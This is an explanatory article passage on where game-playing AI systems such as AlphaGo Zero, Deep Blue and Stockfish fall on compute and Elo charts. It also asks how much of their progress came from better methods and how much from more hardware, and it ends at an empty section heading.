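# Game-playing AI systems on compute charts: outliers, and whether method or scale explains them

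## How game-playing systems are placed on compute charts

Researchers often track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by estimating how many arithmetic operations went into each system and plotting that number on a logarithmic axis against the system's date or performance. Most systems fall into a broad rising band. Game-playing programs often fall outside it, and the best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that the London company DeepMind published in October 2017.

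On charts of training computation, AlphaGo Zero stands far above nearly every other system of its date. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* put its training computation at 300,000 times that of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, thought it so untypical that they fitted one of their trends without it and its sibling AlphaGo Master. News reports of the time, however, presented it as needing less computing power than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, "using less computing power and only three days of training time", according to Goodhill's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go*. Scientific American wrote that its training involved four tensor processing units (TPUs, Google's chips for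 neural networks), against 48 for its predecessor.

The four chips were used for playing, not training, which mostly resolves the conflict. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that the two finished programs ran on 4 and 48 TPUs during their match. Silver and Hassabis (2017) used the same playing hardware for the chart of falling power consumption in *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement. Neither the TPU counts nor the chart covers the machines that produced the millions of practice games from which AlphaGo Zero learned. The press accounts most likely took a number for playing and applied it to training.

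### Training compute and play-time compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a system, including those used to generate games by self-play. Play-time compute, also called test-time or inference compute, is the number of operations the trained system uses to choose its moves. Both are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Because the totals are huge, some authors use petaflop/s-days instead. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or about 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

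AlphaGo Zero is built around a neural network, a very large adjustable formula that takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The program plays much better when it uses tree search, which examines possible continuations before choosing a move, than when it simply plays the network's most probable move. The search follows one line of play from the current position. At each step it picks either a move that has done well on average so far, or one that it has seldom tried and to which the network gives a high probability. When it reaches a new position, it runs the network there once and includes the resulting estimate in the average for every move along the path. It then starts again from the current position. After many such passes, the program favours the move that the search visited most often.

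Search during play made AlphaGo Zero much stronger. Silver and colleagues rated its network at 3,055 on the Elo scale of playing strength when it chose moves without search, and the full program at 5,185 when it had five seconds a move.

Self-play uses the search to make training data without any human games. The program begins with a random network and plays both sides of a game, searching before every move. For each position, it records which moves the search ranked highest and which side won the game. Training then adjusts the network so that its raw output more closely matches the search results and the game's outcome. The improved network makes the next round of searches stronger, which produces better games for further training.

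The loop takes a lot of computation because the program has to generate its own training data by playing games, unlike a network trained on existing photographs. By OpenAI's rule of thumb, learning from one example takes about as much computation as three runs of the network. During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations to choose each move, and most of those simulations ended in a run of the network. Playing the games therefore took up almost all the computation. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI systems, makes the same point in its 2024 analysis of the largest training runs, and for that reason calls AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero "non-central examples of modern machine learning".

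Training compute and the compute used during play are also partly interchangeable. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks on the board game Hex and found that extra training could make up for a smaller search during play, and the reverse. A program's strength therefore depends on its hardware and thinking time as well as on the program itself. A chart that plots only training compute or only play-time compute omits part of the compute behind that strength.

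### Three charts and three kinds of outlier

A compute chart shows publication date on the horizontal axis and training compute on the vertical axis. A point far above its neighbours represents a system trained with unusually large compute for its time. The chart does not show how good the system was or whether the compute was well used.

Sevilla and colleagues built such a chart from 123 notable systems published between 1952 and 2022, and found that training compute doubled about every six months from 2010. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a database with over 3,000 entries by September 2025, shows nearly the same pace, 4.4-fold a year since 2010. Sevilla and colleagues took the logarithm of each system's compute and measured, in standard deviations, how far it lay from the average for systems published within two years of it. They called a system large-scale if it was published in 2016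 or later and lay at least 0.76 standard deviations above that average. They say they first picked these systems by eye and then chose the threshold to fit. The threshold is low, since about 22% of all systems would meet it if the logarithms followed a bell curve. AlphaGo Zero is an extreme member of this high-compute group.

Game systems fit this chart worse than systems in any other field. Vision and language systems each follow a fairly steady trend. For the 13 game systems since 2009, the 95% interval for the doubling time runs from −4.1 to 35.5 months (a negative value means compute is shrinking), which is too wide to establish a trend. Some of the scatter comes from systems that used exceptionally little compute. The systems that Sevilla and colleagues excluded for this reason often came from new domains such as poker, the card game Hanabi and hide-and-seek.

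Identifying outliers this way is somewhat circular, because each outlier is measured against a trend that it helped to set. Sevilla and colleagues also fitted a line to record-setters alone, meaning systems that used more compute than any before them. For record-setters since 2016, a straight line accounts for 66% of the variation with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero included, and 93% without them. When Epoch AI put the pair back into its own data, the best fit became a trend with a sudden slowdown in 2018. OpenAI's widely quoted doubling time of 3.4 months also comes from a chart on which AlphaGo Zero is the highest point.

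A chart of strength against date might show the rating of the best chess program in each year. A point far above the trend line marks unusual progress, which can come from either a better method or a much bigger computer.

Telling these causes apart requires a chart of strength against compute. Jones's version includes a compute frontier, the best strength that any system of a given family reached at each amount of compute. A new system well above the frontier is unusually efficient, meaning that it is stronger than expected for its compute. Its position depends heavily on whether the chart uses playing hardware or training compute. AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee while playing on a twelfth of the TPUs, but it lies far to the right on a chart of training compute, where its efficiency is an open question.

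A hypothetical Go program, Pebble, illustrates the differences. Suppose other programs of its date take about 10^20 FLOP to train, and the best of them is rated 3,000. The record has been rising by 100 points a year, and with the usual method, each tenfold increase in training compute adds 300 points. Pebble uses 10^22 FLOP for training and reaches a rating of 3,600.

| Chart | What an outlier means | Where Pebble falls |
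| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute against date | Unusual spending | 100 times its contemporaries: an outlier |
| Strength against date | Unusual progress | 3,600 where the trend predicts 3,100: an outlier |
| Strength against compute | Unusual efficiency | 3,000 + 2 × 300 = 3,600: exactly on the line |

Pebble's makers gained their lead by using more compute. If a rival had reached the same strength of 3,600 with 10^20 FLOP, it would stand out on the chart of strength against compute but not on the chart of compute against date. Both programs would be at the same height on the chart of strength against date.

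### Estimating training compute

A system's date is easy to look up, but its training compute usually has to be estimated because developers often leave it out of their papers. OpenAI used two methods to estimate it.

The more direct method is to count operations. One works out how many multiply-and-add steps the network performs on one example and doubles that, since each step is two operations. Multiplying by three then allows for the learning step, which costs about twice as much as the run of the network before it. The last factor is the number of examples. AlexNet went through 1.2 million images 90 times:

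1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion steps × 2 × 3

OpenAI gives the result as 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, or about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP.

When a paper lacks the details for such a count, one can multiply chips by time by speed, and then by an assumed utilisation, the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that real training achieves. AlexNet's creators reported five to six days on two graphics chips, each capable of 1.58 × 10^-3 petaflop/s. With OpenAI's usual assumption of 33% utilisation:

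2 chips × 1.58 × 10^-3 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33

OpenAI gives this as 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. Multiplying the printed inputs gives 0.0056 and 0.0057, so the two methods agree slightly better than they do in OpenAI's own figures. The methods differ more for Neural Architecture Search, which trained 12,800 small networks to find a good design. The count gave 22 petaflop/s-days and the hardware method gave 31.

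OpenAI aimed for its estimates to be right within a factor of 2 to 3, and within a factor of ten for systems from before 2012. Much of the uncertainty in the hardware method comes from utilisation, which Epoch AI says is typically 30–50% for large runs. In its worked example, the image generator ImageGPT used 2,500 chip-days, which comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP at 30% utilisation and would come to 1.35 × 10^22 at 50%. Errors of this size hardly matter on a chart that spans twenty orders of magnitude, but they matter more when comparing the efficiency of two similar programs.

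With game-playing systems, it is hard to decide which computation to count. For DQN, DeepMind's early network for Atari video games, OpenAI counted only the learning updates and left out the computation spent on playing. This barely changes the estimate, because DQN chooses its moves without a search. AlphaGo Zero does search, so the same method would miss nearly all of its computation. Preliminary work can also go uncounted. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes the usual measure as covering only the training of the final version. For AlphaGo Zero's final 40-day run, that measure excludes an earlier three-day run, which produced the network DeepMind used to tune the search settings.

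Published figures can also differ by far more than a factor of 3. OpenAI's multiple of 300,000 implies about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, whereas one of Epoch AI's tables lists it at 6.5 × 10^20, close to the poker program Libratus at 5.5 × 10^20. On charts that use the higher figure, AlphaGo Zero is far above its neighbours. Even that figure is large only for its date. The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary, for xAI's language model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, over 3,000 times as much.

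### Measuring strength: the Elo rating

For the strength axis, most studies of board games use Elo ratings. What counts is the difference between two players' ratings. If one player is d points ahead of the other, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win is worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. For d = 100, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is 0.64, so the stronger player should take 64 points from 100 games. For d = 400, 10^(−1) is 0.1, and 1/1.1 is 0.91, or 91 points from 100 games. (The manuscript by Silver and colleagues prints the formula with the natural exponential in place of the power of ten. That would give 62% for a lead of 200 points. The 75% they state for the same lead fits the power of ten, so the printed formula is probably a slip.)

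The Elo ratings of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master can be checked against a match between them. In a tournament at five seconds a move, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 and AlphaGo Master 4,858. That 327-point lead implies about 87 wins in 100 games. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 in a separate match with two hours a side.

Rating differences become less reliable as they grow. A player 800 points ahead should score 99%, and would win all 100 games in more than a third of 100-game matches. A 100–0 result therefore shows that the gap is large but gives little indication of its size. The gap of 2,130 points between AlphaGo Zero and its own network without search implies that the network would win about one game in 200,000. Nobody plays enough games to measure that directly, so such numbers rest on a chain of opponents of intermediate strength.

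Elo ratings are also purely relative. Adding 1,000 to every rating in a group changes none of the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary. Jones set it at perfect play, which is possible for Hex on small boards. Go has no such reference point, and a comparison like Goodhill's, between almost 5,200 for AlphaGo Zero and about 3,700 for Ke Jie, the best human player, depends on games between humans and machines. Silver and colleagues included AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui, the European champion, and Lee Sedol for this purpose, but two matches are weak evidence for placing humans and machines on the same scale.

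The system also assumes transitivity, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C by a predictable margin. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this rule completely, so ratings there carry no information. Jones worried that something similar might distort the Hex results, so rated every program a second time by its games against one top opponent. The results were noisier but had the same shape.

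Silver and colleagues themselves raise the limitation most relevant to AlphaGo Zero, writing that without the human matches, AlphaGo's ratings would be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". A plausible mechanism is that a program trained against its own earlier versions becomes very good at beating those versions in particular, so its score against them overstates how much it has improved against other opponents. On a chart of strength against date, this bias would make a jump look bigger than it was.

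### Discontinuities

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure well above what past progress would lead one to expect. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a human's.) The size of a discontinuity is the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same gain, so it depends on how fast the field was already improving. A gain of 200 Elo points in one year equals 20 years of progress in a field that had been gaining 10 points a year, but only about 1.3 years in a field that had been gaining 150.

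Suppose the record in some game has risen from 2,000 to 2,400 over ten years, or 40 points a year. The trend predicts 2,440 for next year. If a new program reaches 2,640, it is 200 points above the trend, a discontinuity of five years. But suppose 240 of those 400 points came in the last three years. Extrapolating from those three years alone gives 80 points a year and a predicted record of 2,480. The new program is then only 160 points above the trend, a discontinuity of two years. There is no formula for choosing which years to use, and AI Impacts says it extrapolates by judgment.

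By this measure, AI Impacts finds a discontinuity of a bit over five years in the chess computer records of 2007. It considers jumps of more than about ten years rare in technology generally, with around five verified examples. It excludes first steps from zero, such as a new brand's first scooter, because they would count as infinitely many years of progress without being informative.

A related worry applies to the claim that AlphaZero was a discontinuity in playing several games with one system. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. AI Impacts had not investigated the claim, but asked whether anyone had previously tried to improve on that measure. If hardly anyone had, there was no real trend for AlphaZero to break.

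## Chess programs: decades of faster hardware and better software

Chess has the longest record in which researchers can separate the contribution of hardware from that of software. Alex Bernstein had a program playing full games on an IBM mainframe by 1957. The rules have not changed since then, the Elo scale gives a common measure of strength, and many old programs still run. Researchers can therefore run a 1990s program on current hardware, or slow a current program to 1990s speed, and measure the effect in Elo points. Most of these programs use hand-written rules rather than a trained network, so the relevant compute is play-time compute.

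Like AlphaGo Zero, chess programs choose their moves by tree search, and the number of positions grows very fast with depth. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the example of a game with ten possible moves at every turn. Looking four moves ahead, counting each player's move separately, means 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means a million. Real programs skip many unpromising lines. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) cites an estimate that a program must be about six times as fast to look one move further.

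She also describes an experiment from the 1970s in which Ken Thompson played versions of his program BELLE against each other at different search depths. One extra move of depth added around 200 Elo points between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that. A tenfold speedup allows about 1.3 extra moves of depth, so at that rate it would add about 260 points. The team behind IBM's Deep Blue planned with a similar figure of 200 points for each tenfold speedup.

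If computers get faster at a steady exponential rate, ratings should rise by roughly the same number of points every year, even if nobody improves the programs. Steady improvement in the programs would also produce a straight line, so the shape of the rating chart alone does not show how much each contributed.

### The rating lists and the jump of 2008

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) rates programs by playing them against one another at tournament speed, and its results go back to 1984. Grace found that the rating of the best program on the SSDF list rose fairly smoothly between 1985 and 2007, by about 50 points a year. Estimates for longer periods are a little lower. L. Stephen Coles calculated a gain of about 40 rating points a year from 1960 to 1994, and Thompson and colleagues calculated 37.6 a year from 1957 to 2019.

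The SSDF tests programs on standard hardware, but it changes the standard over time. Its December 1996 list includes results from a Pentium 90, and by 2008 it was running programs on a 1,200 MHz Athlon. The gain of 50 points a year therefore reflects faster machines as well as better programs.

The five-year jump that AI Impacts dated to 2007 is almost certainly the same as the four-year discontinuity in 2008 in its *Historic trends in chess AI*. The chart has one point for the end of each year, so a rise between the end of 2007 and the end of 2008 could be dated to either year.

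The jump coincides with a change in the test hardware. Around the end of 2008, the SSDF moved some programs from the Athlon, which had 256 MB of memory, to a 2.4 GHz Q6600 with 2 GB. The new machine had twice the clock speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. A new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time, so it is hard to tell from the chart how much of the jump came from the hardware.

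Grace separates the two effects using the other programs on the list, which gained an average of 120 points at the changeover. At 50 points a year, a jump of four to five years is 200 to 250 points. The new machine would then account for about half of the jump, leaving 80 to 130 points, or around two years of ordinary progress, for the software. This split is rough because Deep Rybka 3 may have gained more or less than the average program from the extra cores.

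The software part of the jump was probably real. Two other lists, the Computer Chess Ratings List (CCRL) and the Chess Engine Grand Tournament (CEGT), did not change their hardware at that time, and both show a large jump. On the CCRL chart, only two changes of leader stand out between 2006 and 2013, and both were new versions of Rybka. Twelve others are barely visible.

In early 2012, all the top programs on the CEGT list dropped by around 200 points, although the 2011 software was still available. The organisers had most likely changed their method. This artefact was as large as the 2008 jump, so a discontinuity on a single list deserves some suspicion.

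### Deep Blue

Deep Blue first played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996. It won the first game but lost the match 4–2. IBM then upgraded it heavily, and in May 1997 Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½.

The 1997 machine had 30 ordinary processors running at 120 MHz and 480 chips designed only for chess. The ordinary processors searched the first few moves of each line and passed the resulting positions to the chess chips. Each chip searched a little further and evaluated the positions in its own circuits, which is much faster than using software. Together they examined about 200 million positions a second. The Internet Chess Club (2025) gives this speed for the 1996 machine, which had 256 chips. The timeline in Coding Horror's *Chess* lists 100 million for 1996 and 200 million for 1997, which better fits the near-doubling in the number of chips.

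Deep Blue was far faster than any ordinary computer of its time. It examined some 35,000 times as many positions a second as a Pentium 150, a typical home processor of the mid-1990s, which examines about 5,600 when it runs the modern program Stockfish 9. The much later Core 2 Duo PC that Coding Horror tested reached only 4.45 million positions a second, a speed that Deep Blue's predecessors had passed by 1991. These speeds are not strictly comparable, because programs differ in how much work they do on each position.

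The gap in strength was also large. Rebel 6, one of the leading PC programs, had an SSDF rating of 2,415 on a Pentium 90 at the end of 1996, while Kasparov was at about 2,850. A 435-point lead implies that Rebel would have scored about 8 points in 100 games against him, though any comparison between human and machine ratings gives only a loose estimate.

Deep Blue was mainly an outlier in spending. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of the hardware used for top-level computer chess peaked in 1996 and 1997 and has fallen since. After Deep Blue's match, developers went back to cheap machines, and chess programs surpassed human champions again with much less hardware.

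### A modern program at 1990s speed

How much hardware would Deep Blue's result have required with better software? A forum user who writes as hippke tested this with Stockfish, an open-source program that has been at or near the top of the rating lists for over a decade. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, used version 8, which still relied on hand-written evaluation rules. (A hardware overhang is a situation in which existing computers could do much better than current software allows.)

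To simulate old computers, hippke limited the number of positions that Stockfish could examine in a game, and ran about 10,000 matches between Stockfish, slower copies of it and a series of older programs. The results gave a rating for each amount of search. Published benchmarks then linked the amount of search to processor speed, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), and processor speed to a calendar year. By hippke's estimate, the compute figures could be off by 20%, and the years by up to two.

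Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400 at the speed of a 2019 PC, around 100,000 MIPS. At 68 MIPS, its rating fell to 2,850, equal to Kasparov's. Intel's 100 MHz 486 processor, introduced in 1994, runs at about 70 MIPS, so a home computer with this software could have played at the champion's level three years before Deep Blue did. It is less clear whether that computer would have matched Deep Blue itself, because a six-game match decided by one point gives little evidence of Deep Blue's exact rating.

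The result is often summarized as better software being worth two orders of magnitude in compute, or ten years. The compute figure is imprecise, with estimates ranging from a factor of about 30 to 1,000. Elsewhere, the post gives two to three orders of magnitude, and one commenter read only about 1.5 off the graph for programs from around 2000.

The discussion under the post brought out several corrections, most of which make the gain a little smaller:

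- Old processors get less chess out of each instruction. The Pentium 150 examines about 20 positions a second per MIPS, and a recent Ryzen examines about 47. (The comment in which hippke gives these ratios has them the wrong way round, but the conclusion drawn from them is right.) Stockfish on a real 486 would therefore run at perhaps half the assumed speed, a loss of about 18 months of hardware progress.
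- The test gave Stockfish 1 GB of memory, which was almost unheard of on a 486. Hippke thinks that this makes less than a year's difference.
- Modern databases of solved endgames are worth about 50 Elo points, and a 1994 disk could not have held them.

None of these comes near to closing a gap of ten years.

A 2021 forum thread, *Old code (dedicated comp) vs New code (Stockfish) Tournament*, reports an independent test with a similar result. cpeters slowed Stockfish 12 to imitate a 45 MHz processor and gave it only 8 MB of working memory for positions. It scored 41.5 points out of 42 against the Tasc R30, a dedicated chess computer rated 2,350. The thread lists Stockfish's rating as 2,867, almost exactly hippke's level, but a rating based on such a lopsided score cannot be precise. The test also used a throttled modern processor, at about 500 positions a second. Another participant suggested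 an emulator that reproduces the timing of old hardware, which would have been a fairer test.

### Why neural networks suffer more on slow machines

Hippke also tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that evaluates positions with a large neural network, as AlphaZero does. It reached a rating of about 3,000 at the speed of a Pentium 200. Stockfish 8 needed about half as much compute for the same rating. On fast hardware Leela is ahead, and it gains slightly more from each increase in compute.

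The likely reason is that a large network needs a great many multiplications to evaluate one position. A program with hand-written rules can examine thousands of positions a second on an old processor, enough to look several moves ahead. Leela would examine far fewer and would depend almost entirely on the network's initial evaluation. Modern graphics chips save much of the time by doing the multiplications in parallel, but a PC from 1994 had nothing comparable. Hippke added that some networks might not fit into old machines at all. A commenter objected that a program could still run such a network, though more slowly, by loading one layer at a time.

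Stockfish itself now uses a neural network, though one that needs much less computation. Since version 12, released in 2020, its default evaluation has been NNUE, a small network designed so that one move changes only a few of its inputs, which lets the program update its previous calculation instead of starting again. NNUE runs on ordinary processors, and cpeters had it switched on in the match at 45 MHz.

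The rating lists are weak evidence of how much stronger the network made Stockfish. Hippke puts version 11, the last without it, at about 3,500 on the CCRL list, and Thompson and colleagues use 3,547 for version 13. Top programs draw most of their games against each other, which compresses rating differences, and CCRL has adjusted its methods before, so this seemingly small gain of about 50 points may not reflect the actual improvement. None of Hippke's tests compares the two kinds of evaluation in otherwise identical programs.

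### An old program on a modern computer

Slowing down a new program answers only half of the question. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked for the other half and offered prizes of up to $10,000 for a convincing answer.

Christiano divides progress into better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. Suppose a new program beats an old one while using 1% of the old hardware, and the old program needs 10,000 times the new hardware to keep up with the new one. The first result is a pure software gain on the task the old program was designed for. The second factor is larger because it also includes adaptation, since programmers in the 1990s had no reason to write software that would make good use of a computer from 2020. Christiano wanted both measurements because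 the difference between them shows how large the adaptation is.

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke matched an old program, Rebel 6, against a new one, Stockfish 13. Stockfish won all 1,000 games in the first attempt, which gave no usable rating difference. In a longer run of 1,911 games on rented servers, Rebel drew 18 and won none. This implies a rating gap of 941 points, give or take 63.

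Stockfish 13 had a rating of 3,630 at this speed, so Rebel's would be 2,689. Rebel's rating on its original Pentium 90 was 2,415, so about 200 times as much compute added only 274 points. Stockfish on the new machine is rated 1,215 points above Rebel on the old one. Hippke attributes 23% of that difference to compute and 77% to software.

The result depends on the order in which one makes the changes. Putting hippke's two experiments together gives a rough table of all four combinations:

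| | Mid-1990s PC | Modern PC | Gain from hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rebel 6 | 2,415 | 2,689 | 274 |
| Stockfish | 2,850 | 3,630 | 780 |
| Gain from software | 435 | 941 | |

Software accounts for 941 of the 1,215 points (77%) if the hardware changes first, but only 435 (36%) if the software changes first. The difference of about 500 points appears only when the new program runs on the new machine, so there is no neutral way to assign it to either hardware or software. It is a rough measure of what Christiano calls adaptation. The table is approximate because the figure for Stockfish on the old machine comes from version 8 at the speed of a 486, and the ratings come from different lists. Version 13 on a Pentium 90 would probably rate above 2,850, which would make the difference smaller.

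Over shorter periods, adaptation seems to matter less. Hippke also compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Version 3 needed about 32 times as much compute to match version 13. In the reverse test, version 13 matched version 3 with about one-thirtieth of its compute, although that figure rests on only ten games. The similar figures suggest that most of the eight years' work would have helped on the older machines too. Over the same period, good desktop processors became about eight times faster at running Stockfish, which raised version 3's rating by 189 points.

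Even here, the percentage depends on how the total gain is measured. Stockfish's developers played the versions against each other and measured a gain of 631 points. On the CCRL list, where the versions face many different opponents, the gain was 379. The same 189 points are 30% of the first gain and 50% of the second. Silver and colleagues worried about this self-play bias with AlphaGo, and here it makes the apparent progress two-thirds larger.

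Hippke attributes the difference in compute's share of the gains (about 50% over ten years and 22% over 25) to diminishing returns. According to a comment on Christiano's post, doubling a program's compute adds about 300 points when it starts with very little, around 70 in the normal range, and about 30 after ten doublings. An old program already running on a very fast machine gains little from another decade of hardware improvements, so software appears to account for most of the progress over long periods.

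### Dividing the credit over the whole record

Grace subtracted the expected contribution of hardware from the total rate of improvement. She concluded that hardware accounted for about half of the 50 points a year, but called the estimates "very noisy". Estimates of the gain from faster processors vary widely. People on chess forums commonly estimate that doubling processor speed adds 60 points, which would be 30 points a year if speed doubles every two years. But when Grace broke down the 120-point gain on the SSDF list, the extra cores and the 64-bit system explained most of it. That left only 0 to 30 points for the doubled clock speed, or at most 15 points a year at the same rate of doubling.

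Software accounted for at least some of the improvement, because chess programs also got better on equal hardware. On the CCRL list, the best program of 2013 for a given number of processors was rated 256 points above Rybka 1.1, the best of 2006, a gain of about 37 points a year.

Thompson and colleagues find a much larger role for hardware. They collected ratings and speeds for chess programs from 1957 to 2019, using games against humans up to 2006 and the World Computer Chess Championship after that. They fitted a straight line to the ratings of 31 programs against the logarithm of positions examined per second. Each tenfold increase in speed was associated with 242 more rating points, and the line accounted for 88% of the variation in strength. They attribute the remaining 12% to other factors, such as algorithmic improvements independent of computing power.

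Programs and computers improved over the same decades, and the regression has no separate measure of software quality. Its slope therefore includes any software progress that kept pace with hardware, so this result does not show that software contributed only 12%.

The study's own numbers can illustrate this. Chess programs became about ten times faster every seven years. If a tenfold speedup adds only 120 points to any given program's rating, and programmers add another 17 points a year through better methods, ratings rise by 120 + 119 = 239 points in seven years. The regression would then show a slope of 239 points per tenfold speedup with an almost perfect fit, and would attribute almost none of the gain to software, although better methods produced about half of it.

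That example is close to what happens when the program stays fixed. Rebel gained 274 points from a 200-fold increase in compute, or about 120 for each factor of ten. Stockfish 8's rise from 2,850 to 3,400 comes to about 170 for each factor of ten. Both are well below 242. The comparison somewhat understates hardware's contribution, because both programs were already strong and returns diminish at the top. But those diminishing returns are also the best evidence that the slope includes software improvements. Every fixed program's curve flattens, while the line through successive programs stays fairly straight over eight orders of magnitude, which is only possible if programmers keep finding ways to use the extra speed.

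Positions per second is also an imperfect measure of hardware. More efficient code raises it on the same chip, and the regression counts the increase as more computing power. Replacing the evaluation rules with a slower but more accurate neural network lowers it, and the regression then counts any gain in strength as something other than compute.

Thompson and colleagues also defend their causal reading with two other arguments: engineers have shown by experiment that the same program plays better with more compute, and companies would hardly have spent so much on hardware that did not help. Both are good evidence that compute matters, but they do not establish how much of the 242 points it would have delivered alone. Thompson and colleagues come close to conceding this in their conclusion, where they credit computing power "(and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it)" with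 half or more of the improvement across the fields they studied. By that wording, the 88% for chess is the combined share of hardware and the software changes needed to use it. Grace's estimate of half seems a better guess for hardware alone, with a wide margin on either side.

The same difficulty affects estimates for current AI models. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Epoch AI suggests that much of the measured gain in training efficiency may come from a few "scale-dependent" innovations, which help more as training compute grows. Stockfish's lead over Rebel similarly grew with better hardware, from 435 points on an old PC to 941 on a new one.

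Go programs fit a straight line less well than chess programs. For 104 Go programs since 1990, Thompson and colleagues found almost the same slope as in chess, 246 points for each tenfold increase in compute, but compute accounted for only 49% of the variation. A new search method, Monte Carlo tree search, made Go programs much stronger from 2006 onwards. In 2008, the developers of the program MoGo both adopted this method and moved to supercomputers, so MoGo's point on the chart reflects a better method and a much bigger machine.

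## AlphaGo in 2015 and 2016: how far ahead of the trend it was

In October 2015, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won a match 5–0 against Fan Hui, a professional player and three-time European Go champion. Fan Hui won two of five informal games played at a faster pace. AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that such a win had seemed at least ten years away. In March 2016, a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. DeepMind later named the two versions AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee.

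AlphaGo has become a standard example in arguments about whether AI progresses smoothly or in jumps. Its lead ranges from about one year of ordinary progress to more than ten, depending on which earlier trend one assumes and how much one adjusts for its unusually large computer.

### Two networks and a search

A Go player has about 250 legal moves to choose from each turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess. Programmers also never found good hand-written rules for judging a Go position, so the approach that worked in chess failed. Monte Carlo tree search evaluates a position by playing many quick games from it to the end, called rollouts, with partly random moves, and averaging the results.

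AlphaGo kept the rollouts and added two neural networks, which AlphaGo Zero later combined into one network with two outputs. DeepMind trained the policy network, which supplies the move probabilities, on 28 million positions from games between strong amateurs on KGS, an online Go server. Its best version predicted the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier network. DeepMind then trained a copy further through 1.28 million games of self-play against its earlier versions, in which it learned to prefer moves that led to wins. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

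AlphaGo's value network estimates who will win. Silver and colleagues at DeepMind first tried training it on complete human games, but it memorised them because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result. Its error was 0.19 on positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. They then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a separate self-play game, and the errors were 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

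AlphaGo's search works much like AlphaGo Zero's, but it evaluates new positions differently. It runs the value network once, plays one rollout, and averages the two results. On a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win), a network estimate of 0.4 and a lost rollout give (0.4 − 1)/2 = −0.3. The policy network trained on human games suggests which moves to examine. A copy of this network trained further through self-play was a stronger player on its own but made the search worse, presumably because it concentrates on a single best move while humans consider several.

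AlphaGo's policy network takes about 3 milliseconds to choose a move, while the simple formula that picks rollout moves takes only 2 microseconds. Because the networks are so slow, AlphaGo ran them on graphics chips (GPUs). DeepMind built a single-machine version with 48 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 8 GPUs, and a distributed version with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. The distributed version played Fan Hui, and even it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Training the networks took about a month on 50 GPUs, not counting the games that supplied the value network's positions. Most of the debate about AlphaGo's hardware has been about what it used during play.

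### Go programs before AlphaGo

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. Amateur Go players progress through kyu ranks and then dan ranks, which run from 1 to 9 on the KGS server, while professionals have a separate dan scale. One amateur dan equals about one handicap stone, which is roughly a free move for the weaker player at the start. Silver and colleagues equate one amateur dan with 230 Elo points, or a 79% chance of winning for the stronger player.

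Go programs had been gaining about one stone a year when Grace wrote her report in 2013. Zen, one of the strongest, gained close to one dan a year on KGS from 2009. Estimates for earlier decades are much less reliable. Grace cites a warning from David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, that programs in those decades seldom entered human tournaments and so had no proper ratings.

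By 2015, Zen and its commercial rival Crazy Stone had reached 6 dan on KGS. In DeepMind's tournament at five seconds a move, Crazy Stone was rated 1,929 and Zen 1,888, while AlphaGo was rated 2,890 on a single machine and 3,140 in its distributed version. The single-machine version won 494 of its 495 games against other programs. AlphaGo won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone even when it gave a four-stone handicap.

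The day before the Lee Sedol match began, the policy researcher Miles Brundage pointed out in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) that this tournament left out the newest programs. Facebook's darkforest, the work of one or two people, had climbed two to three dan in a few months to reach a solid 5 dan. Zen19X, an experimental version of Zen, was briefly in the 7 dan range in January 2016, reportedly because it now used neural networks. At 230 points per dan, a 7 dan rank would be about 2,120 on DeepMind's scale. So other programmers were already making fast progress with neural networks, but their best program was still about 770 points below single-machine AlphaGo.

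### What the networks added

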